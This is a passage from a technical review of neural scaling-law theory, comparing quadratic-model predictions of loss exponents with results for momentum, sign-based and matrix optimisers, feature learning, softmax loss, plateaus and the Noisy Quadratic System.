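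However, directions behind the frontier still contribute to the loss. Their errors oscillate around zero, and until k reaches about 1/λ, the squared error shrinks only as 1/(k²λ). If ω is above 1, so little of the loss lies in slow directions that these oscillations dominate the remaining loss. Most of their contribution comes from directions with λ near 1/k, which held about k^(-ω) of the initial loss and retain about 1/k of that share, so the loss falls as k^(-(ω+1)).

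In the worked example with a = 2 and b = 0, momentum raises the exponent from ½ to 1. With momentum, the excess loss is about 0.010 after 100 steps and 0.00011 after 10,000, compared with 0.044 and 0.0044 for gradient descent.

Volkova and colleagues give the accelerated exponent as ω + 1, which is correct only for ω above 1. If β = ω, the Chinchilla and AdamW fits imply that ω is between 0.28 and 0.38. At ω = 0.38, the accelerated exponent is 2ω = 0.76, not 1.38. Bach conjectures that replacing the 2 in the momentum factor with a larger number 2ρ, and adjusting the denominator to match, changes the exponent to min(2ω, ω + ρ). This would improve the exponent only when ω is above 1.

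### Momentum with sampled gradients

Momentum accumulates gradient noise along with the gradients. Bach adds noise of the kind found in linear regression, with a > 1. The noise's contribution to the loss settles at a constant under gradient descent, but grows as k^(1/a) over k steps of Nesterov momentum. For a = 2, taking 100 times as many steps makes this contribution ten times larger.

Practitioners usually avoid this problem by keeping the momentum factor fixed, often at 0.9. *Dimension-Adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) proves that for random features this gives the same exponents as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without momentum, since fixed momentum only acts like a larger step size.

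An alternative is to lengthen the memory of past gradients as training proceeds, while shrinking the step size for the momentum part. In the best version, this step size shrinks as k^(-1/a), because about k^(1/a) directions are active after k steps. Momentum then effectively replaces k with k^(2-1/a), so the steps exponent becomes (2 - 1/a)ω when a is above 1.

A better optimiser leaves the approximation error the same, because it does not change what the model can represent. It reaches that error in fewer steps. For a = 2, a model of width d needs about d^(4/3) steps instead of d².

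The predicted gain for language models is modest. The spectra implied by the printed Chinchilla constants and the AdamW runs have a = 1.21 and a = 1.29, which would raise the data exponent by 18% and 22% respectively. The refit implies a = 0.95, which would give no gain. Ferbach and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can improve the exponents when a is below 1.

They also trained LSTMs, an older type of language model, and varied how quickly the momentum step size shrank. Training diverged when the step size shrank more slowly than k^(-0.6). Between k^(-0.6) and k^(-0.9), the loss fell faster with compute than under SGD, and at k^(-1) it fell with the same exponent as under SGD. The best result came at about k^(-0.7), which would correspond to a ≈ 1.4. This matches the theory, but the baseline was SGD, which people don't use to train large language models.

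Ferbach and Paquette (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, combined a similar schedule with AdamW. On transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the combination used up to 40% less compute than a tuned AdamW, and its advantage persisted or grew with model size. A better exponent would produce a growing advantage, but AdamW's settings becoming less suitable for larger models could also produce one.

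### Updates that use only the sign

Sign-based SGD is sign descent with sampled gradients. Its step size stays fixed as the loss falls and the gradients shrink, so it speeds up relative to SGD. Kim and colleagues show that for random features this changes the exponent on the number of steps from x to 2x/(2 - x), so 0.5 becomes about 0.67.

The noise is worse because, at a constant step size γ, it adds a term proportional to γ²d when a > 1, and this term does not fall with k. Wider models therefore need smaller steps. For a > 1 and b < 1, the best γ falls as d^(-(a+b)/2), which exactly cancels the speed-up. A model of width d still needs about d^a steps to reach its floor, and the compute-optimal exponents are the same as for SGD.

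Sign-based SGD has a better compute-optimal exponent mainly where gradient noise is the bottleneck for SGD. That requires b > 1, but all three fits to language models imply b < 1. Lowering the step size near the end of training extends the improvement to some spectra with small b, including the one implied by the printed Chinchilla constants. For that spectrum, though, the exponent relating excess loss to compute would rise by less than 1%.

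Based on a heuristic argument and simulations, Kim and colleagues conjecture that Adam follows the same law. If so, an optimiser can improve the exponent within a training run without changing the exponent obtained when its settings are tuned for each scale.

### Five optimisers on real language models

Volkova and colleagues carried out over 250 training runs with two families of transformers, one based on OLMo 2 and the other on Llama, each with its own web dataset. The models had 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. The study compared five optimisers:

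- AdamW rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients.
- Muon and Scion orthogonalise the update to each weight matrix, so that all its directions receive similar strength.
- Shampoo rescales each matrix update using statistics that approximate the curvature.
- SOAP runs an Adam-like method along the axes that Shampoo finds.

They first fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each optimiser. The margins are leave-one-out standard deviations.

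| Optimiser | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4966 ± 4612 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 1084 ± 453 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 2.11 ± 0.03 |
| Muon | 1148 ± 133 | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 110 ± 80 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 1.90 ± 0.01 |
| Scion | 449 ± 541 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 58 ± 28 | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 1.80 ± 0.11 |
| Shampoo | 3580 ± 4024 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 96 ± 973 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.07 |
| SOAP | 2175 ± 4723 | 0.44 ± 0.05 | 75 ± 83 | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.23 |

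AdamW has the best fitted exponents of the five, but the exponents are not comparable across rows. E describes the text, so it should not depend on the optimiser, but its fitted values range from 1.80 to 2.11. That difference is larger than AdamW's entire data term at 10 billion tokens, which is about 0.17. In these fits, smaller exponents evidently compensate for a lower E.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) had earlier fitted Muon and AdamW separately. Muon had a higher size exponent than AdamW (0.186 against 0.156) but a lower data exponent (0.207 against 0.280). The fitted formulas imply that Muon becomes worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. This forecast is weak, because with 20 tokens per parameter the predicted losses differ by only 0.002, which is less than the typical error of either fit (0.003 and 0.005).

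Volkova and colleagues instead propose one formula for all optimisers,

L = E + A/(r_N N)^α + B/(r_D D)^β.

They fit the five shared constants to the AdamW runs, then hold them fixed and fit only the size factor r_N and the data factor r_D for each other optimiser. A data factor of 2 means the optimiser reduces the data term as much as AdamW would with twice as many tokens.

| Optimiser | Size factor, OLMo | Data factor, OLMo | Size factor, Llama | Data factor, Llama |
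|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96 | 2.08 | 1.02 | 1.41 |
| Scion | 0.95 | 1.99 | 0.95 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| SOAP | 0.95 | 2.57 | 0.98 | 1.75 |

The size factors are all close to 1, as the quadratic predicts. The data factors range from about 1.2 to 2.6 and differ a lot between the two families, so they don't depend on the optimiser alone. When Volkova and colleagues replaced tokens with training time on the OLMo models, Muon's size factor became 1.22 and its time factor 1.01. The split between the two factors therefore depends on whether one measures training in tokens or time.

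For every optimiser, the shared formula had less than half the mean squared error of the separate fits when it was fitted to models below 1 billion parameters and used to predict the losses at 1.5 billion. This is good evidence that the shared formula is safer for forecasting.

The shared formula's better predictions are weaker evidence that the exponents are equal. A slightly wrong formula with two free constants can still predict better than one with five, because noise affects it less. On the OLMo runs used for fitting, the shared formula's error was about 0.0003 for each optimiser other than AdamW, while the separate fits had errors of 0.00001 to 0.00002. On the Llama runs, the shared formula's error was 0.00004 to 0.00007. Two factors per optimiser evidently miss some of the differences between optimisers.

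### Does the quadratic imply a shared exponent?

The quadratic does produce a pure data factor in one case, when the change to the optimiser only rescales the number of steps. Changing the step size of gradient descent and adding fixed momentum both do this. Then r_N is 1, r_D is the ratio of effective step sizes, and the exponent does not change.

Nesterov momentum does change it. Volkova and colleagues try to reconcile this with their formula through the power transform mentioned earlier, which allows for a difference in scale between the quadratic's loss and a language model's:

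C_D × (C_2/D^ω)^p = B/(r_D D)^β.

With p = β/ω, the constant C_2 affects r_D, and ω no longer appears as an exponent.

The difficulty is that ω differs between optimisers. If β is 0.38, then p must be 0.76 for gradient descent, where ω = 0.5, but only 0.38 for Nesterov momentum, where ω = 1. Halving the quadratic's excess loss would therefore reduce the language model's data term by 41% with gradient descent but only 23% with Nesterov momentum. A difference in scale between two losses can't depend on the optimiser used.

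If p were the same for both optimisers, Nesterov momentum would have twice the data exponent of gradient descent in the language model too. The shared exponent is therefore an assumption of the empirical formula, and Volkova and colleagues have not derived it from the quadratic.

The experiments don't refute the quadratic's predictions about momentum either, because those predictions compare momentum with plain gradient descent, which is not one of the five optimisers.

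### Evidence for different exponents

In May 2026, Ramani and Jain reported in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* that the size exponent depends on the optimiser. They trained random-feature regressions using simplified versions of several optimisers. The input variances fell as i^(-a). For each optimiser, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the loss at five widths from 200 to 5,000 features.

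The table also gives R², the share of the variation in log loss that the line explains.

| Optimiser | Exponent, a = 1.25 | Exponent, a = 2 | R², a = 2 | Exponent, a = 3 | R², a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Diagonal rescaling, for AdamW | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Matrix rescaling, for Muon | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
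| Direct solution, for Shampoo | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Sign descent | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.18 | -0.01 | 0.00 |

Ramani and Jain write in their main text that R² exceeds 0.95 for everything except sign descent on steep spectra, but their appendix contradicts this for gradient descent and diagonal rescaling. Although a low R² is partly inevitable when the line is nearly flat, the gradient-descent exponent at a = 2 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.18.

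A more serious problem is that the iterative methods ran for only 2,000 steps at every width. At a = 2 and width 5,000, gradient descent's loss was still 86% above the best achievable loss. By the frontier argument, this is because gradient descent at the step size used learns only about 77 directions in 2,000 steps at a = 2, assuming the features inherit the inputs' spectrum. Every width in the fit was larger than that, so adding features could hardly help.

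Matrix rescaling replaces each curvature with its square root, which halves the effective a and doubles the steps exponent. By the same estimate, it reaches about 6,000 directions, more than the widest model has. This would explain why its exponent is so close to the direct solution's.

The experiment therefore shows a real difference in learning speed, but it doesn't show that the size exponent of fully trained models changes. Ramani and Jain acknowledge that part of the effect comes from the limited number of steps, and they describe their curves as finite-budget scaling. In the Chinchilla formula, the effect would belong mainly in the data term.

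A theoretical result agrees with this. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) proves that Muon scales better than gradient descent in a simplified model that stores associations between items. Like most of the theory, it uses gradient descent as the baseline, not AdamW.

### Evidence for equal exponents

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) compares AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon on language models. The loss fell as a power of compute, with nearly the same exponent of about 0.05 for all three. To reach a loss of 2.635, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified Muon.

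Leaving the irreducible error E out of those fits makes the exponents look more alike. If E were about 1.8, an exponent of 0.05 for the whole loss would correspond to about 0.16 for the excess loss near that point. A difference of 0.02 between two excess-loss exponents would then appear as only 0.006.

Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) make the most careful case that different optimisers share a data exponent, in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*. They trained a single layer to reproduce the choices of a fixed "teacher" layer, using the same logarithmic loss as language models. One part of the loss shrinks as the weights grow and the predictions become more confident, and the other arises because noise keeps the weights from lining up with the teacher's.

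Under SGD, the confidence part and the alignment part both fell with an exponent of about 1/3. Under Adam, the confidence part fell with an exponent of 0.48 and the alignment part with an exponent of only 0.08, so no single power law described a training run. A higher learning rate makes the confidence part smaller but the alignment part larger.

When the learning rate and batch size were retuned for each amount of data, however, the lowest achievable loss fell with the same exponent, 0.341, for both optimisers. Across seven optimisers, twice the confidence exponent plus the alignment exponent was close to 1, and the tuned data exponent was consistent with 1/3. As with sign-based SGD, a faster fall in loss within one run did not lead to a better exponent after tuning.

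This supports the shared exponent in the formula of Volkova and colleagues, but not their derivation. The 1/3 comes from the logarithmic loss and does not require a power law in the data, whereas the quadratic's exponent depends on the spectrum. The experiment also uses only one layer, with 32 inputs and 128 outputs, and does not vary the model's size.

### What range of scale would settle the question?

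The most direct test, which requires no fitted formula, is to measure how many tokens AdamW needs to match the loss another optimiser reaches with D tokens, using models of the same size and a range of values of D. The ratio of AdamW's token count to D stays fixed if the optimisers differ only in their constants, and grows as D^q if the other optimiser's data exponent is 1 + q times AdamW's.

| Increase in tokens at fixed model size | Growth of the ratio, q = 0.05 | Growth of the ratio, q = 0.2 |
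|---|---|---|
| 6.7-fold, as in Volkova and colleagues' runs | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| 10-fold | 1.12 | 1.58 |
| 100-fold | 1.26 | 2.51 |

Imperfect tuning limits what such a test can detect. Ramani and Jain estimate that differences in how well researchers tune AdamW can shift a measured speed-up by 0.2 to 0.3, or about 14% to 21% of a typical speed-up of 1.4. A 20% increase in the exponent should therefore be detectable even between 30 and 200 tokens per parameter. However, Volkova and colleagues report only one data factor per optimiser, averaged over all training lengths. Detecting a 5% increase would take about a hundredfold range, such as 5 to 500 tokens per parameter.

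Experiments also have to cover a wide range of model sizes, because the speed-up may change with size. Ramani and Jain report that Wen and colleagues saw the speed-up of Muon and SOAP over AdamW shrink from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Neither a fixed data factor nor a better exponent predicts this decline. But Chen, Qiu and colleagues, who scaled the optimisers' settings more carefully, found that the speed-up stayed at about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

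Ramani and Jain propose comparing AdamW and Muon at four model sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on the compute-optimal number of tokens. These sizes span only a tenfold range, and because model size and data increase together, the test could not show which of the two exponents had changed. Separating them would require a grid of runs with sizes from about 100 million to 10 billion parameters, a hundredfold range of tokens at each size, and both optimisers retuned at every point.

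## Where do deep networks depart from the quadratic?

The quadratic has fixed features, a squared-error loss, directions that do not interact, and positive, constant curvatures, none of which a deep network has. Some of these differences change only the coefficients A and B, which are fitted to data anyway. Others change the exponents, so a and b no longer determine α and β as derived, and a few change the form of the law.

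### Features that change during training

A model with fixed features learns only how much weight to give each one, while a deep network also changes the features. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) extends the random-feature model to include feature learning. The first layer of its network mixes the underlying directions into d features, and the second layer combines the features into a prediction. Both layers train, whereas in the random-feature model only the second does. The prediction is still linear in the input, but the loss is no longer quadratic in the weights, because the weights of the two layers are multiplied together.

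This multiplication lets training accelerate. The larger the weights in one layer, the more a change in the other layer affects the prediction. Once the weights have grown large, the speed of learning is roughly proportional to the length of the solution learned so far. If training has reached direction j, the squared length is the sum of x_i² up to j. For b above 1 this sum stays bounded, but for b below 1 it grows as j^(1-b), so the speed grows as j^((1-b)/2). Learning direction j then takes about j^(a-(1-b)/2) steps instead of j^a. The loss beyond direction j is still proportional to j^(-(a+b-1)), so the steps term becomes

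k^(-2ω/(1+ω)) instead of k^(-ω).

Bordelon and colleagues reach the same exponent by requiring feature growth to be consistent with the fall in loss. They call a target hard if b is below 1 and easy if it is above 1. For hard targets, feature learning raises the exponent, nearly doubling it when ω is small. In the worked example with a = 2 and b = 0, the exponent rises from 1/2 to 2/3. For easy targets, feature learning lowers the loss by a constant factor but does not change the exponent.

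The size exponent stays at a + b - 1 for hard targets partly because the first layer in Bordelon and colleagues' model can only recombine the d features it started with. Without that restriction, a network with a single feature could rotate that feature to match the target exactly, and the loss would have no size term. The model therefore shows that feature learning can speed up training without changing the size exponent, but not that feature learning always leaves the exponent unchanged.

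Since the steps term improves and the size term does not, larger models become a better use of compute. In the worked example, the best width grows as C^(2/5) instead of C^(1/3), and the excess loss falls as C^(-2/5) instead of C^(-1/3).

All three fits to language models imply a hard target, so the correction would apply to each. If β = 2ω/(1+ω), then ω = β/(2-β), and the implied spectrum changes considerably.

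| Fit | a, fixed features | b, fixed features | a, learned features | b, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla constants as printed | 1.21 | 0.13 | 2.09 | -0.75 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.55 | -0.21 |
| AdamW runs of Volkova and colleagues | 1.29 | 0.20 | 2.09 | -0.60 |

With feature learning, the refit no longer implies an awkward value of a below 1. A constant number of tokens per parameter would imply a ≈ 1.6 rather than a = 1. But a + b equals 1 + α with or without feature learning, so feature learning alone does not explain why Meterez and colleagues measured a much lower sum in a trained language model.

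Bordelon and colleagues tested the new exponent on nonlinear networks. They first trained four-layer networks to reproduce functions on a circle, built from waves whose strengths followed a power law. The target's smoothness and the activation function set a and b. The exponents predicted from the spectrum at initialisation were accurate for both hard and easy targets.

Results on images were mixed. For a convolutional network trained on a million generated handwritten digits, the exponent predicted from the spectrum was 0.3 with fixed features and 0.46 with feature learning, and the measured loss followed the second prediction well. On CIFAR-5M, about five million small colour images, the loss followed the prediction at first and then fell faster than predicted. One possible reason is that the network built features that were not combinations of its initial ones, which the model does not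 allow.

They also trained a four-layer transformer on web text with plain stochastic gradient descent. Early in training, the loss exponent was roughly twice as large with strong feature learning as when the features barely moved. The theory assumes squared error, so it does not strictly cover this experiment.

If the theory is right, measurements on fixed features are still somewhat useful. The new exponent increases with ω, so an architecture that learns faster with its features frozen should also learn faster when they can change. Bordelon and colleagues point out that this could reduce the compute needed to search for architectures, but the prediction needs more testing.

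### A logarithmic loss instead of squared error

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, argue that softmax and the logarithmic loss together produce a power law in training time, with an exponent of 1/3 whatever the spectrum. Lee and colleagues found a similar exponent, 0.341, after tuning their optimisers.

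The argument uses a single layer that learns to copy the probabilities of a fixed teacher layer. Suppose the student's logits already have the right proportions but are too small overall. Write s for their scale and s* for the teacher's, which is much larger. The teacher is almost certain about nearly every input, and once s is fairly large the student is too. The student's remaining loss comes from inputs where the two highest logits are nearly tied, such as a sentence about a favourite pet that could continue with "dog" or "cat". A tie is close enough to matter if the gap, before scaling, is below about 1/s. As long as the data contain such near-ties, their share is proportional to 1/s, and therefore

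L ≈ c/s

for some constant c. Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to the slope, c/s². So s³ grows in proportion to the number of steps, s grows as k^(1/3), and the loss falls as k^(-1/3).

In this argument, a single direction, the overall scale, produces a power law without any spectrum, whereas the quadratic needs many directions to produce one.

The argument holds only for intermediate values of s. If s is too small, the student's probabilities are still nearly flat, and the loss falls differently. Once s is close to s*, the loss is quadratic in s and converges exponentially. The same happens throughout training if the teacher's probabilities are nearly flat.

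Liu and colleagues checked the argument with a layer of 32 inputs and 128 outputs. When they gave either the teacher or the inputs a power-law spectrum, the loss still fell with an exponent of about 1/3. They then removed the softmax and trained the same layer with squared error. With inputs of equal variance, the loss fell exponentially. With a = 2, it fell as a power law with an exponent close to 1/2, as the quadratic predicts for b = 0. The comparison is convincing because changing only the loss function made the exponent depend on the spectrum.

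For language models the evidence is less direct. Liu and colleagues first checked whether next-token probabilities are peaked enough for the theory, which requires logits with a standard deviation of roughly 4.6 or more. Random Gaussian logits over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens give the entropy of the printed Chinchilla fit, 1.69, when their standard deviation is about 6.9. Liu and colleagues then evaluated saved checkpoints of four Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted each model's later losses with a constant plus a power of the sum of step sizes so far, which Li and colleagues call intrinsic time. The exponents were all close to 1/3, and the four curves nearly coincided after the constants were subtracted. Three OLMo 2 models gave similar results.

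The spread of the Pythia models' logits does not fit the simple derivation. It grew with an exponent near 1/3 at first but then levelled off, while the loss kept falling as before, so the later improvement must come from the logits' proportions and not their scale. Liu and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their single layer when they added weight decay, which keeps weights from growing, but they have only a heuristic explanation for the exponent in that case.

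The predicted data exponent of 1/3 lies between the two Chinchilla estimates for language models, the printed value of 0.28 and the refit value of 0.366, which is about 1.6 standard errors above 1/3. Liu and colleagues point out that the Chinchilla runs used different step sizes, so the number of tokens was not exactly proportional to intrinsic time. A larger difficulty is that Barkeshli and colleagues' two recipes gave average data exponents of 0.41 and 0.51 on the same text. Their random walks, also learned with softmax and the logarithmic loss, gave 0.75. The walks choose evenly among about 13 neighbours, so their probabilities may not be peaked enough for the theory to apply, but this would not explain the higher exponents for real text.

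Bordelon and colleagues' transformer is another awkward case because its exponent depended on how much its features could change. But those measurements came from early in training, when Liu and colleagues expect different behaviour.

If the one-third law governs language models, the loss is still a power law in D, but β doesn't depend on the data's spectrum, so a can't be inferred from the ratio α/β. The theory has no counterpart to the size exponent α, which would need a separate explanation.

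### Plateaus and directions that interact

A convex quadratic has no plateaus other than its minimum, and each direction learns independently of the rest. In *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) study phase retrieval, which has other plateaus and couples the directions. The task is to recover a list of weights w* from only the squares (x·w*)², as when a detector records the intensity of light but not its phase. The inputs x are Gaussian, with variances λ_i that fall as i^(-a) for a above 1. The model predicts (x·w)², so its squared error is fourth order in the weights.

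Two totals determine the loss: s = Σ λ_i w_i², the size of the model's output, and u = Σ λ_i w_i w*_i, its overlap with the target. With the target scaled so that both should reach 1, gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight at the rate

4λ_i(1 - 3s)w_i + 8λ_i u w*_i.

Progress in each direction therefore depends on all the others through s and u. If all inputs have the same variance, two equations for s and u describe the whole process. With a power-law spectrum, the rate of change of each total depends on another total that weights the directions by a higher power of λ_i, so adding an equation for the new total always introduces another unknown.

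Braun and colleagues nevertheless prove that training passes through three phases.

1. The random initial weights hardly overlap with the target. The overlap grows exponentially until it is noticeable, which takes a time proportional to the logarithm of the number of directions.
2. The totals s and u approach 1 as the model learns the high-variance directions. Most individual weights are still wrong.
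3. With s and u close to 1, the rate of change simplifies to about 8λ_i(w*_i - w_i). Each direction now converges independently and exponentially, as in a quadratic.

In the third phase, the number of learned directions grows as time to the power 1/a, as it does in the quadratic. Braun and colleagues measure the average squared error of the weights, because the loss can be small while most weights are wrong. The late-time equations imply that the loss has the same exponent as the quadratic with b = 0, which is 1 - 1/a. In this problem, non-convexity delays the start of the power law without changing its exponent. A larger a shortens the escape in the first phase but makes the weights converge more slowly in the third.

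A network can also have many plateaus in succession. A layer consists of interchangeable units, such as neurons or attention heads. From this, *Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild smoothness conditions, the output of any such layer is approximately quadratic in its weights when the weights are close to zero. The loss is then of fourth order in the weights, whereas the derivation assumes a quadratic loss. Phase retrieval is a special case. In this approximation, a small two-layer network, an attention layer and a convolutional layer differ only in a matrix that depends on the input.

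If the data satisfy certain orthogonality conditions, the directions separate. The strength z of each one then grows as

hz(x - z),

up to a constant factor, where x is its final value and h its curvature in a model with fixed features. From a tiny initial value ε, the strength grows exponentially at a rate hx, so it remains invisible for a time of about log(1/ε)/(hx) and then rises suddenly. The loss falls in steps, with one plateau for each direction.

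With many directions, these steps merge into a smooth curve. Ziyin and colleagues derive a power law for this curve when the growth rates and the contributions to the loss both follow power laws. In the notation used here, the growth rate hx is proportional to i^(-(a+b/2)), so the steps exponent becomes (a+b-1)/(a+b/2). This is smaller than ω if b is positive and larger if b is negative. Unlike in a quadratic, starting near zero delays learning in directions with weak targets.

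The table compares the steps exponents for a = 2.

| Model | b = -0.5 | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, fixed features | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Two-layer linear network of Bordelon and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| Neural quadratic form of Ziyin and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Feature learning alone does not determine how the exponent changes. The networks in the two lower rows both learn features, but for positive b the two-layer linear network is at least as fast as the quadratic, while the neural quadratic form is slower. In the two-layer linear network, progress in any direction speeds up learning in all directions. In the neural quadratic form, it speeds up learning only in that direction, and each direction has to start from almost nothing.

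Ziyin and colleagues confirmed their exponent in a network designed to have the required structure, but an ordinary network trained on the same task did not show the power law. Their approximation tracked small networks closely under gradient descent, momentum and Adam when the initial weights were small, but failed when the weights started large. They acknowledge assuming a power-law spectrum without explaining where it comes from.

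They also do not derive a size term, but they prove that, within their approximation, a layer wider than a limit set by the rank of the data can be replaced by a narrower one without changing the predictions at any point in training. Extra parameters past that limit add no new directions, which is one way d could be much smaller than N, as the comparison with Chinchilla required.

### When extra width makes the loss worse

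A network that learns its features can also find good directions itself, whereas spectral truncation assumes they are given. In *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026) analyse a two-layer network whose d neurons square their inputs. The data have m components of equal variance, and so no power-law spectrum, but the target's squared strength along the i-th direction falls as i^(-b), with b above 1.

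Girardin and colleagues consider networks fully trained on a fixed set of D noisy examples. With enough data, a network of width d learns the d strongest directions of the target. Its error is the total strength of the remaining directions, which is proportional to d^(-(b-1)). This is the size term of spectral truncation with a = 0.

As the network gets wider, it begins to fit the noise in the examples. If weight decay is weak, this adds an error of about dm/D, the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Balancing this error against the one that shrinks with width gives a best width proportional to (D/m)^(1/b), beyond which the total error rises. If examples are scarce, the total error peaks near the width at which the network can fit all of them exactly, then falls again and levels off. In the main experiment, with m = 400 and b = 2.5, trained networks matched the predicted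 curves closely.

In the Chinchilla formula, loss always falls as N grows, so an optimal width requires a law of a different form. The rise in loss past that width depends on training to convergence on a fixed sample, and well-chosen weight decay removes it. In a single pass through fresh text, both causes are absent, because the network does not converge and never trains on the same noise twice. Girardin and colleagues obtain their results with a method from statistical physics that they have not made rigorous for narrow networks, and they do not claim that the exponents carry over to deep ones.

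### Curvature that changes during training

In phase retrieval, we can write the Hessian exactly. At w = 0 every curvature is negative, so the origin is a local maximum. At the two solutions, w* and -w*, every curvature is positive, and the spectrum again falls as i^(-a). So a quadratic fitted at the start of training would have the wrong sign of curvature in every direction, while one fitted at the end would be accurate.

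Large networks still have negative curvature. Meterez and colleagues found some negative eigenvalues in the Hessian of their language model. In a true quadratic, one direction of negative curvature would let the loss fall without limit, but in a network, gradient descent moves away from the current point exponentially fast only until the curvature changes. As in phase retrieval, this movement can end a plateau without affecting the later power law.

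The largest curvatures also behave differently from those of a quadratic. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues reported that when gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, a network's largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/γ, the stability limit for a quadratic, and then stay near it. The loss still fell over longer periods, though not at every step. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

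The edge of stability by itself should change the constants more than the exponents, because the exponent on the number of steps k depends on the slow directions. A steady rise in the curvature of those directions would change that exponent. If all curvatures grow as k^q, the total progress along each direction grows as k^(1+q), and the loss falls as k^(-ω(1+q)).

Bordelon and colleagues' faster exponent is one case, with q = (1-ω)/(1+ω). In the worked example q is 1/3, so all curvatures double whenever the number of steps grows eightfold. At a fixed step size γ, this growth cannot continue once the largest curvature reaches 2/γ. The faster power law should then end, unless the step size shrinks or the curvatures in the slow directions keep growing relative to those in the steep ones.

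Meterez and colleagues found that the spectrum of their language model hardly changed during the second half of training, but the quadratic could still give the wrong exponent. With q = 1/3, curvatures would rise by only 26% over that period, which is small compared with the million-fold range of the spectrum, yet the exponent would be a third higher than ω.

### Can a quadratic hold late in training?

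People usually defend the quadratic by saying that it only has to be accurate near the end of training, when the network changes slowly. Any smooth loss is approximately quadratic close enough to a minimum, but the defence works only if the network is already in that region throughout the period when the power law appears.

In phase retrieval, the power law appears in the third phase, when the directions have become independent. The quadratic also starts that phase with the right errors, because the slow directions have hardly moved since training began. Both a and b therefore keep their original meaning.

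The softmax layer is a less favourable case. If L = c/s, and time is scaled so that s grows at the rate c/s², the curvature along s after k steps is 2/(3k), which falls throughout training. In a power-law quadratic, the directions still being learned after k steps also have curvatures of about 1/k, so we could not tell the two problems apart from a single measurement of the curvature.

The difference appears when someone fits a quadratic to the softmax loss at step k, matching its value, slope and curvature, and uses it to predict the rest of the run.

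| Total training | Excess loss predicted by the local quadratic | Actual excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| k | 1 | 1 |
| 2k | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 10k | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 100k | 0.75 | 0.22 |

The local quadratic approximates the true loss curve well while training time doubles, but then levels off at three quarters of the starting loss. A quadratic with many directions could approximate the curve for longer if we chose its spectrum to fit, but that spectrum would then summarise the curve rather than be a property of the data that predicts it.

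The defence is harder still for the Chinchilla formula, because the formula compares the final losses of separate runs with different model sizes and training lengths. Even if each run ends in a nearly quadratic region, the formula follows only if those regions share the same a and b, and if the errors at the start of each region vary in the right way with model size and training length. In phase retrieval, the slow weights keep their initial errors, which guarantees the right variation with training length. In a network that has rebuilt its features during training, this has to be checked by experiment.

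## Can a quadratic model predict the losses of real language models?

A quadratic model could predict a deep network's loss even if it is wrong about how the network learns. Li and Maddison tested whether it can, using a quadratic with gradient noise that they call the Noisy Quadratic System. They fitted it to small training runs and used it to predict the losses of runs with up to a thousand times more compute.

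### The noisy quadratic model of 2019

The system builds on a simpler model that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) used to study batch size in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* Their quadratic has 10,000 directions with curvatures of 1/i, close to the spectrum they estimated for a convolutional network. Every direction starts with the same expected error, so a = 1 and b = 0. The gradient noise along each direction has variance equal to its curvature. As in linear regression, a larger batch lowers the noise floor.

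Zhang and colleagues calculated how many steps this model takes to reach a target loss. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps at first, but helps little beyond a critical batch size. In the model, momentum doesn't help with small batches but raises the critical batch size, and rescaling the gradient by the curvature raises it further. They then trained networks on three image tasks and one language task, retuning every optimiser at each batch size, and found the same patterns.

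These predictions were about patterns, not the value of the loss. The 2019 model has no approximation error, so adding directions to it only raises the loss. It therefore can't predict the gain from using a larger network.

### The four terms of the Noisy Quadratic System

Li and Maddison add the missing term through spectral truncation. For a model of width d trained for k steps on batches of n sequences, the predicted loss is the sum of four terms:

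- the irreducible error, L*,
- the approximation error, P Σ_(i>d) i^(-(a+b)),
- the optimisation error, P Σ_(i≤d) i^(-(a+b)) (1 - Q/i^a)^(2k), which they call the bias, and
- the variance, (QR/n) Σ_(i≤d) i^(-(a+r)) [1 + (1 - Q/i^a)² + … + (1 - Q/i^a)^(2k-2)].

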